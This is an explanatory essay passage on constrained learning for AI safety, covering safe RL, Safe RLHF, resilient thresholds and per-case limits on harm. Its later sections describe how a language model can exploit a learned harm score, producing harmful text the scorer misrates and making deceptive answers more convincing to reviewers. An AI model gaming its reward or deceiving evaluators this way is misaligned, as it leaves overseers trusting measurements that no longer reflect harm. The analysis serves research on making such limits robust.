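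This may be tolerable for a patrol, but a robot that could hit someone needs a stricter rule. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. They note that a large weight on safety can produce an agent that is safe because it never reaches the goal. They require the agent to stay out of the unsafe areas for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ.

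Standard training methods can't easily handle the probability that a whole run is safe, so they constrain the average share of time spent in safe areas instead. Used naively, this constraint is far too weak. Suppose a run has 100 steps and δ is 5%. A policy that collides in five steps of every run meets the constraint because it is safe 95% of the time, yet none of its runs is safe. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) makes this objection to average constraints in general.

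The 2019 remedy is to divide δ by the number of steps. The agent must then be safe at least 99.95% of the time. This means it averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run, so at most 5% of runs can contain one. But the constraint also rejects some acceptable policies. A policy with ten unsafe steps in 4% of runs and none in the rest would keep 96% of runs safe, but it would average 0.4 unsafe steps per run, eight times the limit. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving a way to train directly on the probability that a whole run is safe.

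For a task with no fixed end, the 2019 guarantee holds only up to a time chosen in advance, and extending that time requires a much stricter limit on unsafe time. With δ at 5% and rewards that lose 1% of their value per step, covering 100 steps requires keeping the share of unsafe time, discounted at the same rate, to about 1 in 5,500, while covering 1,000 steps requires about 1 in 46 million.

Some requirements should hold without exception. In *Saute RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aim for constraints that hold with probability one, and they also change the agent's state, adding the remaining safety budget to it. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with a fuel limit that holds at every moment, a limit on average emissions, and a limit on the probability of excessive wear. Specifying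 a requirement therefore includes choosing among these forms as well as setting a threshold.

### Three faults in a reward

Constraints help with some kinds of reward misspecification more than others. They fix the problem when the designer knows every goal but gets the weights between them wrong. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. But a household that cannot price a scuffed wall can probably say how many scuffs a month it would tolerate. In the monitoring problem, constraints work even though no choice of weights would.

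Sometimes nobody wrote the requirement down. Suppose the agent blocks a fire exit while it waits at R1. It can satisfy both monitoring requirements and still block the exit, because neither requirement covers the exit.

Sometimes the requirement is stated but poorly measured. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues count a region as monitored whenever the agent is inside it, even if the agent's camera faces a wall. The multiplier keeps rising until the measured share reaches the threshold, whether or not the agent is watching the region. A constraint is still safer than a fixed weight in one respect, because the pressure eases once the agent meets the threshold, while a fixed weight keeps rewarding the agent for increasing the same poor measure.

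In defense of constraints, explicit requirements make bad measures somewhat easier to spot, since someone can compare "at least a third of the time at R1" with the camera footage. They help less with omissions. A fire officer reading a short list of requirements might notice that it leaves out the fire exit, but could notice the same omission in the terms of a weighted reward. A report that the agent met every requirement might even discourage people from looking for a missing one.

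## A language model with a limit on harm, and the argument's place in AI safety

A designer can measure how long an agent spends at R1 by counting steps. Developers can't measure harm in a piece of text this way, so they train a second model to score it and apply the limit on harm to those scores.

The scores come from a widely used training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. A model that refuses every request is harmless and useless. The constrained version uses two scores:

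maximise over models: average helpfulness − β × distance from the original model, subject to average harm ≤ c

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 paper on applying the trade-off while the model is in use, states the problem in this form. The distance measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets how strongly training resists that movement. Without this term, the model could drift towards strange text for which the scores are unreliable.

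### Safe RLHF

In the early example, *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers also marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. Separating the questions raised agreement between workers to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, from 62% when they gave one overall preference.

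The harm score C is trained on both kinds of label. The comparisons are used to fit C so that it gives the more harmful of two responses the higher score, and the safety marks are used to set its zero point, so that a positive score means "probably harmful". The model behind the score takes the probability of harm to be 1/(1 + e^(−C)), which is 50% when C is 0 and about 5% when C is −3.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to satisfy C ≤ 0. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable margin. They trained with a multiplier, much as in the dual learning of the image classifier, except that they updated the model and the multiplier in alternating small steps.

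They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. Before the second and third, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful, scoring 364 points above Alpaca in human comparisons on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, this gap means judges would prefer its answer about nine times in ten.

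For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. But seven values across four orders of magnitude is a coarse search, and there is a theoretical reason to think a finer one could have succeeded.

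### A problem that a fixed weight can solve

For any weight λ on harm, the best model has a known formula, if the model can take any form at all. It gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × exp((helpfulness − λ × harm)/β)

In an invented example, a prompt has two possible responses. Response A has helpfulness 2 and harm 1, response B has helpfulness 1 and harm 0, and the original model gives each half the time. With β = 1 and no limit on harm, the best model gives A 73% of the time. If average harm may be at most 0.1, the model can give A at most 10% of the time, and a weight of about 3.2 on harm brings it to that rate.

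No fixed weight solved the constrained problem for the monitoring agent, because every policy tied at the critical weights. For language models, the distance term breaks the ties by making one model strictly best at each weight. Some fixed weight therefore solves the constrained problem, provided that some model meets the limit with room to spare. Chamon's objection that the right weight may not exist mostly doesn't apply here, but the objection that nobody knows the right weight in advance still does. With β = 0.1, the model gives A 10% of the time at a weight of 1.22, 50% at 1.0 and 90% at 0.78. A small error in the weight matters more when the pull towards the original model is weaker.

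*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) turns the formula into a method. The method estimates the value of the best model at each λ from the original model's responses, without training anything. This value is a convex function of λ, so its lowest point, which gives the right weight, is easy to find. The method then uses that weight in one ordinary training run.

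### Zhang and colleagues

A real network cannot take every possible form, so the weight that suits the ideal model may be wrong for the network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. Chamon is not one of the six authors, but the work comes from the group of his long-time collaborator Alejandro Ribeiro and others, and it builds on the results about the last trained model that he and Ribeiro published with Elenter.

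Zhang and colleagues identify faults in both earlier approaches. Methods that adjust the model and the multiplier together, as Safe RLHF does, often fail to converge. One-shot methods converge but miss the best model that the network can represent. Zhang and colleagues return to the full loop of dual learning, training the model again after each update of the multiplier. Each update is then based on how the trained network behaves, but the method needs several training runs instead of one.

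They prove that this comes close to the best constrained model, with an error that depends on how well the network can approximate any set of response probabilities. This is the same kind of error as ν in the guarantee for the image classifier.

In their experiments, the threshold is a minimum gain in average safety score over the original model. This suits an experiment better than a regulation, because a required gain of three points is in the units of one particular scoring model, and nobody can tell from it how many harmful responses are permitted. The cap of one percentage point in the recidivism example, by contrast, had a meaning outside the training code.

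The models that supplied the training signal also score the responses in the main tests. Those tests can show whether training reached a required score, but not whether the responses became safer by the same amount. GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, judged an additional comparison, which gives some independent evidence.

Later work seeks stronger guarantees from the training itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and seeks one that holds with high confidence. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to address the oscillation problem so that a designer can use the final model instead of a mixture of earlier ones.

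A limit that applies only to the finished model also permits harm during training. Some methods try out altered versions of the model on people to see which they prefer, and an altered version may be unsafe even if the current one is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a high-probability safety guarantee that covers every intermediate model and every altered version.

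### Should a safety limit give way?

All of these methods need a threshold, and a designer often can't tell before training whether a threshold is reasonable. Meeting it may greatly reduce performance, or no model may be able to meet it. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) proposes choosing the threshold during training. The designer sets a preferred threshold and a penalty for relaxing it. Training then relaxes the threshold until the penalty for relaxing it further would outweigh the gain in performance.

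The right relaxation can be computed because the multiplier equals the rate at which the main loss falls as the limit loosens. It is the point where the multiplier equals the marginal penalty for relaxing. As an invented example, suppose the multiplier is 2 at the preferred limit and falls by 10 for each unit of relaxation u, and the penalty is 5u², so the marginal penalty is 10u. Setting 10u equal to 2 − 10u gives a relaxation of 0.1. An otherwise identical constraint whose multiplier started at 0.2 would relax by only 0.01. Hard constraints therefore relax more than easy ones, as Hounie and colleagues intend.

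This suits the two tasks in their paper. In one, an image classifier should give the same answer for a picture and its rotated or shifted copies. Nobody knows in advance how much of this invariance helps, so a fixed limit would be a guess. In the other, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and the limits keep the model from serving some devices much worse than others. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the idea to agents whose limits are not settled before training.

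When applied to harm, the rule can relax limits that should stay strict. The multiplier is highest where making the model harmless reduces its helpfulness the most. If many users want instructions for something dangerous and the model could write them well, a limit on those instructions greatly reduces helpfulness, so the rule relaxes it more. But the people the limit protects are often not the people who gain from the extra helpfulness.

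A designer can prevent this by heavily penalizing any relaxation of the limit. In the example above, a penalty ten times as large shrinks the relaxation from 0.1 to about 0.018, and Hounie and colleagues show that suitable penalties come as close as desired to a strict limit. But the designer is then choosing a number that trades harm against performance, which is what Chamon dislikes about penalty weights. If the penalty is proportional to the relaxation, the method is equivalent to putting a fixed penalty weight on harm whenever the solution does not go below the preferred limit. With other relaxation penalties, the result also depends on how hard the constraint is to satisfy.

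A more cautious use would be to treat the relaxation as information for the designer. If the method loosens a safety limit substantially, meeting the original limit with the present model and data would reduce the model's performance or be impossible. People can then decide whether to accept the lower performance, improve the model or not release it.

### When the average hides the worst cases

If nine responses in ten have a harm score of −3 and the tenth has a score of +10, the average is −1.7. This satisfies a limit of −1, although one response in ten is almost certainly harmful. Low scores on cooking questions could also offset high scores on questions about poisons.

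Chamon has worked on limits that apply to each case. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, which he co-wrote, replace the average with a condition that must hold with probability one over the data:

minimise over θ: average loss, subject to violation ≤ c on every case

Each training example now has its own multiplier, so good results on one example can't offset bad results on another. At the solution, a case's multiplier equals its influence on the best achievable loss, divided by the probability of encountering that case. A case with a large multiplier matters a lot and is probably missing from the training data.

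Boero and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem that can be solved by hand. The task is to choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible but no larger than any value of x, which varies between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the answer is θ = 0. Someone with only a sample of x values would choose the smallest. If all values are equally likely, the smallest of 1,000 is around 0.001, and more data quickly bring it closer to 0. If values near zero are extremely rare, the error can shrink only as fast as one over the logarithm of the sample size, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

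Their remedy is to cap the multipliers. This is equivalent to letting the model break the limit on some examples for a fixed penalty, and the exceptions tend to be concentrated on a few examples. A lower cap makes the results on new data more predictable but allows larger exceptions. This is an improvement in their illustration, a curve fitted to noisy points, because the exceptions keep the curve from fitting the noise. The same trade-off is worrying for a limit on harm, because the multipliers that reach the cap belong to rare, influential cases, and a rare severe harm is such a case.

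The experiment used a different task, training a classifier to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a programming problem, and did not measure harm. The problems came from two collections, one of which supplied far fewer training examples. Compared with ordinary training, the capped method raised accuracy by 10% on the smaller collection and lowered it by 0.7% on the larger one. So limits on each case can improve accuracy on an underrepresented part of the data with little loss elsewhere.

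Language models present two further obstacles. First, they normally give every possible response a nonzero probability, so a limit on the harm of every response cannot be met unless something else blocks the bad ones. A limit on the average harm for each prompt is more realistic. Second, "probability one" refers to the distribution that supplied the training prompts, and someone trying to extract dangerous instructions will write prompts outside it.

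### A score that training can exploit

The monitoring agent could satisfy its requirement with its camera facing a wall. A language model could likewise satisfy a limit on a learned harm score and still produce harmful text, and this failure is harder to see because nobody can list in advance the texts that the score misjudges.

Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful, and the harm score wrongly rates a tenth of those as harmless. Training then removes every response that the score flags. Of each 100 original responses, 50 safe ones and 5 harmful ones remain, so 9% of the new model's output is harmful while the measured rate is zero, even if training does not favour the misrated responses. But the model is also trained to be helpful, and dangerous instructions that pass as harmless may be more helpful than a polite refusal. If this makes them 2.7 times as likely relative to the safe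 responses, the harmful share rises to 21% while the measured rate stays at zero.

As with the monitoring agent, the constraint puts less pressure on the model once it meets the threshold. Training still pushes the model to be as helpful as possible, and because the limit applies only to measured harm, this favours responses that are helpful and harmful but wrongly rated as harmless.

In the first round of Safe RLHF, the harm score agreed with the workers' safe-or-unsafe label on 95.6% of test responses. In the next two rounds, it agreed on 84.5% and 85.9%. The drop shows that the score's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy on what the model produces afterwards. It doesn't prove that the model had learned to exploit the score, because the prompts had changed as well as the model.

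Dai and colleagues addressed this difficulty by collecting fresh labels and training new scores in every round. People read the answers to measure the final rate of harmful responses, which was low, so the improvement was real on those prompts. A designer could build the same check into the requirement by limiting the share of responses that human reviewers judge harmful. Training would still use the learned score, but only to meet that limit, and a failed review would show that the score had stopped working.

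A limit based on reviewers' labels works for harms that reviewers can recognise, such as insults. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists toxicity, deception and privacy violations as possible subjects of a limit. Deception is harder to limit this way because a reviewer who believes a deceptive answer will label it "safe". A multiplier would enforce a limit only on the deception that reviewers record, and training could meet that limit by making the model's lies more convincing.

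### Chamon's requirements and other routes to safety

The requirements in Chamon's slides are engineering requirements. Besides those concerning group rates, tampered images and collisions, they include a minimum communication rate for each pair of wireless devices and a maximum error in solving physical equations. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, he and his co-authors write of a growing need to "curtail" the behaviour of machine-learning systems, and say that others are trying to secure robustness, safety and fairness.

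Chamon helps direct a master's programme on large language models and graphs, as well as the one in trustworthy AI, according to École polytechnique. His listed research interests are optimisation, signal processing, machine learning, statistics and control. In the terms of these fields, a system is safe when a stated quantity stays within a stated limit.

People have less to specify at the start when a model learns its goals from their preferences. They only need to say which of two responses they prefer, without defining harm or choosing a numerical limit on it. The resulting model scores well by a summary of those choices, but there is no separate statement of what it must not do. Safe RLHF shows that the two approaches can be combined by using preferences to measure harm and a constraint to limit it, though the limit can be no better than the measurement.

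Some researchers want to use formal verification to build what they call "guaranteed safe AI". They would combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes and a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification. The proof would cover every case in the world model, including cases missing from any dataset. Chamon's approach requires less, only examples and a way to measure violations. Its guarantees are statistical, meaning that a trained model will probably come close to meeting its limits on new data of the same kind.

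The choice between a proof and a constraint depends on what people can write down. For a robot in a warehouse, engineers can describe the floor, the machine's motion and what counts as a collision, so a proof is conceivable. Where that description is too rough, they can limit the probability of collision instead. For a chatbot, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so there is nothing precise to prove. A constraint can still use crowdworkers' labels, though these include mistakes.
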